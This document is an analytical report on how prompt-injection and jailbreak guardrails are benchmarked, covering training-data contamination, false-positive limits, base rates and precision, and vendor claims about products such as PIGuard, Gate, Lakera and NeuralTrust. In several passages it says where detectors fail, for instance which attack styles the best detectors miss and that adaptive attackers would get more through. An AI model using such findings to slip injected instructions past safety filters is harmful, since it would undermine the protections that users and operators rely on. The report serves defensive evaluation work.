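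Among the 15 detectors Liu compared, rank on BIPIA had almost no relation to rank on AgentDojo. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.01. Tau is the share of detector pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs, and tau is 0.01 if 53 pairs agree and 52 disagree. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, which could easily be chance with so few detectors. A team that relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai had judged PIGuard effective based on BIPIA in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025).

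PIGuard's training data explain most of this. Its developers published the data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs there, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. The 95.1% counts only attacks from the test half, none of which were in the training data. Training on one half and testing on the other is normal practice, but the same generator produced both halves and the attacks sit in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the score shows that PIGuard recognises BIPIA's style of attack.

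The audit also found that PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts without the surrounding tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Having the attack's wording in the training data did not help when the rest of the input looked different. Horizon-Labs had the best catch rate on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data most likely to contain them. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, so its training data included inputs of the same form as the benchmarks'.

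False positive rates carried over much better. At default thresholds, the detectors flagged from 0% to over 90% of the harmless tool outputs. The rank correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so roughly five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. PIGuard gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated." It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs but would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task.

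False positive rates on ordinary text poorly predicted the rates on tool outputs. Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench outputs. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first two figures to a customer whose own rate would be close to the third. The rate on tool outputs is the easiest thing for a buyer to check, since it takes only a batch of the buyer's own harmless outputs.

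Four detectors (Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2) caught more than half of the attacks in each of the two agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms. Wolf Defender's result needs some caution, because its developers had evaluated it on attacks derived from AgentDojo and have not published its training data. All four missed most of the attacks in BIPIA. They did worst on attacks meant to make the model do an unrelated, harmless task.

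The study simulated the agents' tasks, and real tool outputs are messier. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably get more through. The audits covered two detectors and looked only for exact copies, so they could have missed paraphrased attacks. Liu tested no commercial products sold as online services, so the results don't show that any of those fail in this way, but they do show why a score on one public benchmark isn't enough to tell whether they do.

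### What a careful vendor test leaves open

A vendor that knows about these problems can avoid several of them. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested Constellation Network's detector, Gate, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. They used one threshold for every dataset, chosen to keep false positives to 1% overall. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of the attacks and had an F1 of 97.4%, though flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 84.4% because most of the prompts were attacks.

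They also gave confidence intervals and listed what they had not tested, including very long documents, attacks stored in an agent's memory, and attackers who adapt to the product. They warned that customers run a version with extra training on internal data, so its results may differ.

Gate's results on BIPIA show why the single threshold deserves credit. At that threshold, Gate's F1 on 125 BIPIA items was 80.2%, seventh out of 16 systems. Readjusting the threshold on those same items raised its F1 to 91.9%, above the best rival's 88.0%. A vendor that tuned its product separately for each dataset could have advertised the higher figure alone.

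Gate's headline score, the 97.4% in the paper's conclusion, comes from tests on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on. Goehausen and Sousa used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every part has served as the test. Each test prompt was new to the model, but other prompts from the same dataset were in its training data. This arrangement raised the scores in Fomin's experiment. They also ran leave-one-dataset-out tests, which test the model on a dataset excluded from training, and reported that one dataset, ilion-bench, came out well below the average.

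The comparison with rivals has a related weakness. Goehausen and Sousa took the rivals' scores from papers and product documentation instead of running the products themselves, and marked the scores that a rival had reported about itself. On one dataset, Gate scored 88.7% and Lakera Guard scored 82.3% at the same false-positive rate. Gate may be the better detector, but the gap could also come from Gate's training on that dataset, or from changes to Lakera's product since outside researchers tested it.

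Their table suggests that this kind of familiarity helps other developers too. ILION has the highest score on ilion-bench, a dataset from the same paper as ILION. On several other datasets, the highest-scoring system other than Gate is a detector that the dataset's creators released.

The choice of comparisons to show also favors Gate. According to the abstract, every comparison with a rival is matched to that rival's published false-positive rate. But according to a note under the results table, apart from the comparisons with Lakera, a matched result appears only if matching improves Gate's figure. If the strongest rival doesn't qualify, the table shows a weaker one instead. On a dataset from the company deepset, Gate leads the best rival by 2.8 points at the common threshold, while the matched line below shows a 30.2-point lead over Vigil, a much weaker product.

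The written summary counts eight first places, three seconds and one third, but omits the fourth, fifth and seventh places shown in the table. Goehausen and Sousa disclosed enough for a patient reader to notice this, which few vendors do. Their results are good evidence that Gate detects attacks like those in the 16 datasets, but weaker evidence that it would beat its rivals on a new customer's traffic.

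### Rivals at poor settings

A vendor can avoid outdated scores by running its rivals' products itself, but then it has to choose their settings, and small choices can change the results a lot. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's study, accepts a tag that describes where a text came from. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless τ-bench outputs when they were given the generic tag "other", but 4.4% when they were correctly tagged as tool results. A competitor that overlooked the tag could have published the higher number in good faith.

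In *AgentTrust*, Yang reports an even more extreme figure: NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open toolkit, flagged 98.4% of the harmless actions in the 630-scenario set, compared with 2.1% for AgentTrust. NeMo's input check asks a language model whether to block an input. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the model must answer "yes" to block it and "no" to let it through. The developer chooses the model and the wording of the question. NVIDIA designed this check for messages from users, but Yang adapted it to judge agents' commands, using a custom prompt and DeepSeek-V3 as the model.

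Yang also asked DeepSeek-V3 directly, without NeMo, whether each action was safe, which helps to locate the problem. The model flagged 6 of the 188 harmless actions (3.2%), whereas the NeMo version flagged 185. The model could evidently recognise harmless commands, so the fault must lie in the prompt or in the way the model's answers passed through NeMo. Mixing up "yes" and "no" would not explain it, because the dangerous commands would then have got through, and the NeMo version missed none of them.

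Yang attributes the result to NeMo's design for chatbots and says it is "not a tuning artifact". The design may have contributed, since the sample policy in NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure* bars messages that contain code, which would rule out most of what a coding agent does. But Yang used a different prompt, which the paper does not print, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* tells developers to treat the example prompts as a starting point and to evaluate and customise further before production. The 98.4% comes from one adaptation of NeMo to a job it was not designed for, so it is weak evidence of how often a properly configured NeMo would block harmless chat messages. Yang did release the code for the comparison, so NVIDIA or anyone else can inspect the setup and try a better one.

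The direct test of DeepSeek-V3 also contradicts the paper's claim that AgentTrust was better on every measure. DeepSeek-V3 missed 6 of the 344 dangerous actions, while AgentTrust's rules missed 22. AgentTrust was several hundred times faster and had two fewer false alarms. Its lead in overall accuracy, 95.4% to 85.1%, comes mostly from actions that called for a warning or that DeepSeek-V3 referred to a human. Yang had set the boundaries of those categories.

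A vendor can reduce these problems by publishing every product's settings and inviting each rival to correct the settings for its own product before the test. If the products return scores, the vendor should also compare their catch rates at the same false-positive rate.

### When only the vendor sees real attacks

Vendors can reasonably reply that public datasets are often old and artificial, and that a company screening traffic for many customers sees attacks that researchers do not. The company may also be unable to publish those attacks without exposing customers' data or helping attackers. Liu's results support part of this argument, since detectors did best on inputs that resembled their training data, and a vendor with live customers can train and test on real traffic.

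Private data can therefore be better evidence than a public benchmark, but the vendor decides which part of the data to use and which results to show. Goehausen and Sousa, whose product competes with Lakera's, say that Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.1–0.2% comes from an internal benchmark and from a model calibrated for each customer. A customer may get that rate once the product is set up. However, a buyer can't judge how far the figure applies to its own traffic without knowing how Lakera chose the benchmark's items.

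The solution is for someone other than the vendor to draw the sample. Antivirus testers face the same problem when a vendor supplies the malware. The vendor would first freeze the product's version and threshold. An outside auditor would then randomly sample the messages that arrived afterwards, both flagged and unflagged, from customers who had agreed to take part. Because these messages are newer than the product, they cannot have been in its training data. Some will resemble older attacks, but that is fair if attackers reuse them.

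People who had not seen the product's verdicts would label the messages, and the auditor would publish the counts without the text. The vendor could ask to exclude a message for privacy reasons, but the auditor should report the number of excluded messages and the product's verdicts on them, so that the vendor can't use exclusions to hide the product's misses.

Even a sample drawn this way covers only the vendor's existing customers. If most of them run online shops, a hospital can't assume it will get the same results. The vendor could check this by adapting Fomin's method. It would train a copy of the product without one customer's data, then test that copy on the customer's traffic. If the catch rate falls sharply, a new customer should expect the lower figure, at least until the vendor has trained the product on traffic like that new customer's.

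## What does "zero false positives" prove?

A vendor that reports zero false positives has run its guardrail on some number of harmless items, and it flagged none. This rules out a high false-positive rate but doesn't show the rate is zero. How much it rules out depends mostly on the number of items, and a vendor can advertise zero out of 100 and zero out of 100,000 in the same words.

### The highest rate that fits a zero

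If a guardrail flags each harmless item with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of zero false positives in n harmless items is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the chance of zero false positives in 100 items is 0.99^100, or 37%, so that result is weak evidence against a 1% false positive rate.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

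(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any rate above the limit would have produced at least one false alarm in more than 95% of such tests. The limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Harmless items, none flagged | 3/n | Exact 95% upper limit | Possible false alarms per day at one million harmless requests |
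|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | up to 29,500 |
| 339 | 0.885% | 0.88% | up to 8,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | up to 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% | up to 30 |

The last column is a ceiling, not a forecast. A guardrail with a clean run of 100 may have a true rate of one in a million. But a security team that has to staff the review of alarms can't tell from that test whether to expect 29,500 a day or none. (Testers who report a two-sided 95% interval get a slightly higher limit, about 3.7/n.)

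The second row is a real result. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested its own guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in prompt injections. The guardrail flagged none of them, which is consistent with any false positive rate up to about 0.9%.

The same test shows how hard it is to rank guardrails with a small sample. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged one, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged five each, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 20. A guardrail with a true false positive rate of one in 339 would flag none of them 37% of the time, so the test can't show that LLaDA-Guard is better than Llama Guard 3. The gap between none and five only suggests that LLaDA-Guard does better than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. If two equally good guardrails raised five false alarms between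 them, all on different prompts, the same guardrail would raise all five one time in 16. Granite Guardian's 20 false alarms are clear evidence that it does worse than LLaDA-Guard on such prompts.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Lek and colleagues also tested LLaDA-Guard on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. It flagged about 12% of them. This is better than WildGuard's 23%, but more than ten times the highest rate consistent with the NotInject result.

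### Related items count for less

The formula assumes that the items are independent, and test items often aren't. Suppose a vendor runs an agent on 100 harmless tasks and collects 30 tool outputs from each, for 3,000 in total. The outputs from one task share a format and much of their vocabulary, so a filter that passes the first will probably pass the other 29. The formula that converted correlated judges into independent votes also works here:

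effective items = items / (1 + (items per task − 1) × correlation)

If outputs from the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 outputs provide as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or 441, independent outputs, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.68%. If the correlation is 1, they provide as much information as 100 independent outputs, and the limit is 2.95%.

A clean run gives no direct way to estimate this correlation, because it has no false alarms that could cluster. A cautious reader can count tasks instead. If 100 independently chosen tasks produced no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the share of tasks that would produce at least one is 2.95%. This figure may be more useful for an agent, since a single flagged tool output can stop a task.

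Items from one generator are also related. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 harmless prompts by repeatedly asking ChatGPT-5 for ten at a time. These prompts probably vary less than 1,000 messages from 1,000 customers would. A vendor that uses such a set should say how it generated the items, as Chang and colleagues did.

### A filter that flags nothing also scores zero

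A detector that never flags anything has zero false positives, but it also misses every attack. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found two prompt-injection detectors that came close to this. It tested nine detectors on long documents from four kinds of work: reviewing papers, screening résumés, summarising email and reviewing code. Each kind had 100 generated documents, which were tested with and without planted instructions.

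A detector from Protect AI and another called EVD flagged no harmless documents and missed every attack, on both generated and real documents. The formula puts their false-positive rate on the 400 generated documents below about 0.75%. That figure is correct but of no use to a buyer, because neither detector caught any attacks.

A third detector, PIShield, also flagged no harmless documents, but it caught 87% of the attacks in code, 66% in papers, 55% in résumés and 15% in emails. All three developers could truthfully advertise zero false positives on this test.

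The zeros are probably partly due to the length of the documents. When Liu and colleagues split documents into segments and checked each separately, shorter segments reduced misses for most detectors but increased false alarms. In the earlier comparison of fifteen detectors, a version of Protect AI's detector flagged two-thirds of the harmless τ-bench tool outputs.

A customer can also set up a working product so that it raises almost no false alarms but misses most toxic texts. NeuralTrust ran Microsoft's toxicity filter on 10,753 toxic texts and 10,800 harmless ones. When NeuralTrust counted only texts the filter rated high in severity, the false-positive rate was 0.000 and the catch rate was 3.6%. When it also counted low and medium ratings, the false-positive rate rose to 0.001 and the catch rate to 84%. A customer who insisted on a false-positive rate of zero would give up about 80 percentage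 points of catch rate to avoid about one false alarm per 1,000 harmless texts.

LLaDA-Guard does detect harmful content, with the highest average F1 of the 13 models that Lek and colleagues compared. But none of the benchmarks in that comparison tested prompt injection, so its zero false positives on NotInject come without a detection rate for the attacks that those prompts resemble. ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail, also flagged nothing on NotInject. Two of its three sizes averaged an F1 of only about 35 out of 100 on harmful content, against 85 for LLaDA-Guard, so its result on NotInject may be due more to a tendency to miss harmful prompts than to an ability to recognise harmless ones. Lek and colleagues don't say which size they ran on NotInject.

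### NeuralTrust's zero and its 0.6%

NeuralTrust advertises "zero false positives on realistic benign agent traffic" for its detector of indirect prompt injections. The sample was about 3,200 harmless items from agents and their tools. If the items were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be 0.09%, or about 940 false alarms per million harmless items.

The same report gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% over all 11,149 harmless items in the test, or about 67 false alarms. All of them were among the 7,900 or so items that were not agent traffic, where the rate was therefore about 0.8%. Chance can't explain the zero on agent traffic, because 3,200 items at the overall rate should have produced about 19 false alarms, so the detector really does better on agent traffic of this kind. A zero on a much smaller part of a test can be misleading, because it will often happen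 by chance. At a rate of 0.6%, a random set of 100 items would have no false alarms 55% of the time.

NeuralTrust also deserves credit for putting the zero and the 0.6% in the same sentence of its summary. At its main threshold, the detector caught 99.8% of all injections, and 126 of the 127 planted in the output of agents' tools, so it didn't get zero false positives by flagging nothing.

NeuralTrust doesn't say how many separate agent runs the 3,200 items came from, so the effective sample could be much smaller. It does disclose that the test items are all in English and are a held-out part of the detector's own training corpus. Zero false positives is therefore good evidence of how the detector handles traffic like that corpus, but weaker evidence of how it would handle traffic from a customer whose agents use other tools.

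NeuralTrust's report lists a false-positive rate of 0.000 for two rivals, AWS and Microsoft, on the 10,800 harmless prompts in its jailbreak test. Because the rate is rounded to three decimal places, each rival could have had anywhere from zero to five false alarms. NeuralTrust's own rate was 2.3%, or about 250 false alarms.

Nevertheless, according to the summary, NeuralTrust leads AWS by 18 percentage points "at matched false-positive rates", catching 92.0% of jailbreaks to AWS's 74.1%. The false-positive rates weren't matched, and even NeuralTrust's strictest published threshold flagged 2.1% of the harmless prompts. At a million harmless requests a day, NeuralTrust's main threshold would raise about 23,000 false alarms, compared with at most about 500 at AWS's measured rate. Some customers would accept the extra false alarms to catch 18 more of every 100 jailbreaks, but the comparison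 doesn't show which product catches more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate.

### Where Lakera's 0.1–0.2% comes from

Lakera advertises a false-positive rate that is very low but not zero. In the post announcing its fall 2025 release, Lakera (2025) reports rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%" and attributes them to tuning its detection models on each customer's data. Its competitors Goehausen and Sousa attribute the figure to an internal benchmark as well as to tuning, but they seem to have merged two claims. Lakera's post cites that benchmark only for a 60% reduction in false positives by its new content-moderation model.

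The source is therefore better than the competitor suggests, because false alarms should be measured on data from a customer's own application. But the post doesn't give the sample size, threshold, catch rate or number of customers who reached the advertised rate. "As low as", like AWS's "up to", suggests that the rate is a best result.

The post also compares the figure with false positive rates of around 20% for traditional tools that scan code for flaws. People who use such tools often take "false positive rate" to mean the share of findings that turn out to be wrong, rather than the share of harmless items flagged. Lakera doesn't say which it means for either figure.

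Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, a product page, advertises a more exact figure, 0.16%, again without naming a dataset, sample size or threshold. The two decimal places don't imply a large test, because one false alarm in 625 harmless items gives 0.16%, and so does 100 in 62,500. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.76% for the smaller test and 0.19% for the larger one.

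Outside tests have found much higher false positive rates. Goehausen and Sousa cite results from a 2024 paper which imply that Lakera Guard flagged 12.4% of the prompts in NotInject and 17.4% of the harmless prompts in a WildGuard test set. These results predate the tuning feature, and NotInject's prompts are meant to provoke false alarms, so the results don't refute the advertised 0.1–0.2%. But they show that a buyer shouldn't expect that rate on difficult text before any tuning.

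### Renaming a false alarm

A vendor can also lower its false-positive rate by changing what it counts as a false positive. Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and blocks close matches. It flagged 16 of their 1,000 harmless prompts (1.6%), while Llama Guard 4 flagged one and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 22.

Chang and colleagues then had people and a GPT-5.1-based evaluator inspect the prompts and current models' answers to them. Both judged the prompts harmless. The researchers concluded that the flags reflect "conservative" matching, not real safety risks. But a flag on a harmless prompt is a false positive, so this check confirms that the flags were errors. Chang and colleagues rightly still report the full 1.6%, but a vendor could use the same argument to drop the 16 prompts from the count and advertise zero false positives.

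The paper's two examples also suggest a different cause for these matches. A request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a stored "jailbreak" that asks for a travel itinerary. A request for a debugging exercise for interns matched one that asks the model to act as a coding mentor. Both stored prompts look harmless in the parts the paper prints, so the system may have been matching against mislabelled data. Calling the matches conservative makes them look like a deliberate choice, but removing mislabelled prompts from the store might prevent these errors without causing the system to miss more attacks.

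Both examples are role-play requests, which made up only 100 of the 1,000 prompts. If all 16 false alarms came from that group, the rate for role-play would be 16%. The paper doesn't give the breakdown, and a company that runs a role-play app would need it.

In live use, a vendor could leave some of the harmless requests its product blocked out of its false positive count. Suppose a guardrail blocks 400 of 100,000 harmless requests, a rate of 0.4%. The vendor's staff exclude 250 of these as reasonable precautions and count only the 20 of the other 150 that led to a complaint. The advertised rate is then 0.02%. Complaints undercount false positives because most people whose harmless request is blocked will rephrase it or give up.

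People can reasonably disagree about which requests are harmless. If a bank forbids its chatbot to give investment advice, for example, blocking a polite request for stock tips is correct. The bank and the vendor should agree on such rules before the test and apply them to every item, including those that the guardrail let through.

### When a very low rate is credible

False-positive rates of 0.1% or lower are possible, and a vendor with live customers can measure them easily. Reviewers only have to read the flagged messages, whereas measuring the catch rate also requires searching the unflagged ones. Suppose a guardrail flags 160 of a buyer's 100,000 messages, and reviewers find that 150 of the flagged messages are harmless. The false-positive rate is about 0.15%, with an upper limit of 0.17%. Missed attacks barely affect the result as long as attacks are a small share of the traffic.

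The test traffic should come from the buyer. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide*, which covers the product formerly called Lakera Guard, recommends starting in a mode that records flags without blocking anything. It says around 6,000 representative data points are usually enough to calibrate the product and reduce false positives. This is sensible, but the same data can't also be used to test the product. At a false positive rate of 0.16%, the 6,000 would include about ten false positives, and a vendor could adjust the product until all ten disappeared and then report zero. That result would be weak evidence of how the product handles new messages. If the vendor then froze the product and found no false positives in 6,000 new, independent messages, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be 0.05%.

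A similar doubt applies to another figure from NeuralTrust, which says it cut one classifier's false-positive rate on short transactional messages from roughly 5% to 0%. It did so by finding the errors, generating training examples that covered them, and retraining. This is a good way to improve a product, but NeuralTrust doesn't say how many messages it tested to get the 0%, or whether the classifier had already seen them in training.

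The vendor should also fix the threshold before the test. Otherwise it can get zero false positives from any product that gives scores by raising the threshold just above the highest-scoring harmless item. If the vendor changes nothing else, the upper limit on the false positive rate still holds for new items of the same kind, but the catch rate may be much lower. The limit no longer holds if the vendor writes exceptions for particular test items or retrains the product on them.

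A buyer therefore needs both the false-positive rate and the catch rate, measured on the same version at the same threshold. Lakera's *Baselining Performance Metrics* advises customers to count all four outcomes on labelled data, including missed attacks. Lakera's own advertisements don't report all four. Because real traffic may contain few attacks, a buyer can plant known ones in copies of its own messages and run them through the product without changing its version or threshold. The evidence is much stronger for a guardrail that flags 0.15% of 100,000 ordinary messages and catches most of the planted attacks than for one with no false positives on 339 prompts and no reported catch rate.

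## How many of the alarms will be real?

The share of a guardrail's alarms caused by real attacks, called its precision, depends on the base rate of attacks as well as on the guardrail's catch rate and false-positive rate. The base rate differs from customer to customer, so a vendor can't measure the precision a customer will get in a laboratory. The same product's alarms can be 98% correct in the vendor's test and 1% correct in use.

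### From error rates to precision

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DKnownAI Guard flagged 822 of 852 harmful items and 16 of the 166 items that the vendor's reviewers had relabelled harmless. So 822 of its 838 alarms were real, a precision of 98%. But 84% of the items in that test were harmful, and few companies see such a high share in their own traffic.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 messages through the product, 1,000 of them attacks, and both error rates stay the same. The guardrail flags about 965 of the attacks and about 9,540 of the 99,000 harmless messages, so only 9% of its alarms are real. If just 100 of the messages are attacks, it flags about 96 of them and about 9,630 harmless messages, so only 1% of its alarms are real.

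Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

For a base rate of 1%, that is (0.01 × 0.965) / (0.01 × 0.965 + 0.99 × 0.096), or about 9%.

This is probably too harsh on the product. The harmless items in the test were borderline cases, and ordinary messages should cause fewer false alarms. The test contained no ordinary messages, so it can't show how many fewer. The table keeps DKnownAI's catch rate fixed and shows how much the false-alarm rate matters.

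| Share of messages that are attacks | Precision at 9.6% false positives (as measured) | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 49% |

When a guardrail catches nearly everything and its false-positive rate equals the base rate, about half its alarms are real. Improving the catch rate further barely raises that share, known as precision. At a base rate of 1%, raising DKnownAI's catch rate from 96.5% to 100% would lift its precision from 9.2% to 9.5%, while halving its false-positive rate would lift it to 17%.

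### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge what an alarm means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out what this implies for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack.

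A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 produces 20 real alarms and 10 false ones. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false alarms, and its precision falls to 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does. Several detectors of the time had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the site could tolerate.

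Axelsson also asked how many false alarms an operator would tolerate. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Security experts have long known that the best time to break into an alarmed building is during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax when an alarm goes off.

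The fallacy also applies to the messages a filter lets through. A vendor may advertise that nearly all of them are harmless, but that is mostly because attacks are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 99.96% of the messages that DKnownAI let through would be harmless, but a filter that flags nothing would score 99% on the same measure. It would score 99.9% if one message in 1,000 were an attack.

Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in cybersecurity still did not clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate means in practice.

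### What F1 hides

F1 includes precision, so it might seem to solve the problem. But it uses the precision measured in the test, at the test's own base rate. A filter that flags everything has a catch rate of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate, which gives it

F1 = 2 × base rate / (1 + base rate)

A useless filter that flags every prompt would get an F1 score of 84.4% on the data that Goehausen and Sousa used for Gate, because about 73% of those prompts were attacks. If 1% of the prompts were attacks, the same filter would score 2%.

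Gate's own results show that choosing a threshold by F1 can lead to the wrong one. At its default threshold, Gate caught 98.9% of attacks with 4.2% false positives, for an F1 of 98.7%. At the stricter threshold that Goehausen and Sousa chose for their headline, it caught 95.4% with 1% false positives, for an F1 of 97.4%. If 1% of messages were attacks, the default threshold would give a precision of 19% and an F1 of 32%, while the stricter one would give 49% and 65%. Goehausen and Sousa's choice lowered their advertised F1 by about a point, but most customers would find the stricter setting much better.

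F1 can also put products in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the AI search company Perplexity, tested how well 16 language models found prompt injections in web pages, half of which contained one. When the models were given the pages' HTML code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1, 91.6%, compared with 86.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.3% of the harmless pages, and Opus 5.5 flagged 4.0%. Their accuracy figures imply catch rates of about 97% for GPT-6 Astra and 80% for Opus 5.5. At a base rate of 1%, about 6% of GPT-6 Astra's alarms would be real, compared with 17% of Opus 5.5's.

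The vendor GuardionAI publishes an undated *Prompt Security Leaderboard* that ranks its own product, ModernGuard, first by F1. The last three columns below apply the published rates to 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them attacks.

| Product | F1 | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 86.3% | 84.6% | 16.3% | 846 | 16,137 | 5% |
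| Microsoft Prompt Shield | 43.0% | 27.9% | 2.4% | 279 | 2,376 | 11% |
| Google Model Armor | 18.7% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 107 | 4,653 | 2% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 57 | 297 | 16% |

The published precision figures imply that nearly 60% of GuardionAI's test items were attacks. A filter that flagged every message would therefore have had an F1 of about 74% and taken second place, far ahead of Microsoft. (Four more products appear on the leaderboard, ranked fifth to eighth, with no scores at all.)

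AWS's alarms would be three times as likely to be real as ModernGuard's, but AWS would miss 94% of the attacks. At this setting, AWS could automatically block a few attacks with few complaints in a system that has other defences, but it would be too weak to be the main protection. ModernGuard would block one harmless message in six, so it couldn't run unattended in a customer-facing product. It could work as a first filter that sends suspicious messages to a slower, more careful check, or in a low-volume system where a person already looks at most requests.

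Those judgements hold only for the settings GuardionAI chose, which it describes as medium to medium-high sensitivity. AWS caught 87% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones in DKnownAI's comparison, which used different attacks and counted all of AWS's content filters. With a higher threshold, ModernGuard might also beat AWS at a false positive rate of 0.3%, but the leaderboard doesn't include the figures needed to check.

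### From flagged items to stopped tasks

An agent may pass dozens of tool outputs through a guardrail to finish one task, and a single flag can stop it. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance that a harmless task with 20 checks gets stopped is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

To stop no more than 1% of such tasks, the guardrail would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per check.

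Precision, the share of alarms that are real, also falls. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains one attack among its 20 tool outputs, and the guardrail catches 95% of attacks. Only about one in 190 of the tasks it stops would contain an attack.

Liu measured the effect on harmless AgentDojo tasks, which averaged 3.5 tool outputs each. An older Protect AI detector flagged 3.5% of the outputs and would have stopped 12.4% of the tasks. Version 2 flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1%. The formula predicts 12% and 71%, so independence was a reasonable assumption there. It was less reasonable on τ-bench, where Version 2 flagged 66.9% of the outputs and would have stopped 80.3% of the tasks, compared with the predicted 92%.

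The gap arises when false alarms cluster in the same tasks, for example because one tool's output format always sets off the detector. In the extreme case, the detector flags either all of a task's outputs or none, and a 1% false-positive rate stops only 1% of tasks. The true figure for a 20-step task is usually between 1% and 18%, and a vendor can find it by replaying whole tasks and counting how many the detector would stop.

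### How common are attacks in real traffic?

Vendors and AI laboratories seldom publish the share of attacks in their traffic, and most of the available figures measure something slightly different.

The clearest base rate for prompt injections comes from the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases typical of these attacks, then validated the matches by hand and with grouping rules. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. This is a lower bound, because a keyword search misses attacks that use other wording.

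It also demonstrates Axelsson's point. Of the 20,350 pages the search matched, 10,674 were false alarms, many of which merely discussed prompt injection. That is a false-positive rate of roughly nine in a million, far lower than any guardrail vendor in this report advertises, yet more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms. Google also reported an overwhelming number of false positives in its own scan of Common Crawl, mostly research papers and educational or security articles. A guardrail that caught every injection in Khodayari and colleagues' 1.2 billion pages with 1% false positives would raise 12 million false alarms, more than 1,200 for each real one.

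An agent doesn't visit pages at random, so its base rate may be quite different. Chen and colleagues collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. They took all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier had flagged and a sample of those that matched suspicious phrases. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) received at least four of six votes for an injection.

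That 5.3% is closer to the combined precision of the two filters than to a base rate, which can't be calculated because Chen and colleagues don't say how many pages the agent read. Going by the models' votes, at most about 11% of the classifier's alarms were real, even if every confirmed injection came from those alarms. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a second check can weed out a first filter's false alarms.

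Traditional security teams also receive many alerts for each real attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on the upkeep of detection rules, cites a study of a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or between two and 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed to compromise anything. The centre's precision was therefore either 0.01% or about 27%, depending on whether failed attempts count as attacks. Guardrail vendors should say whether they count failed attempts.

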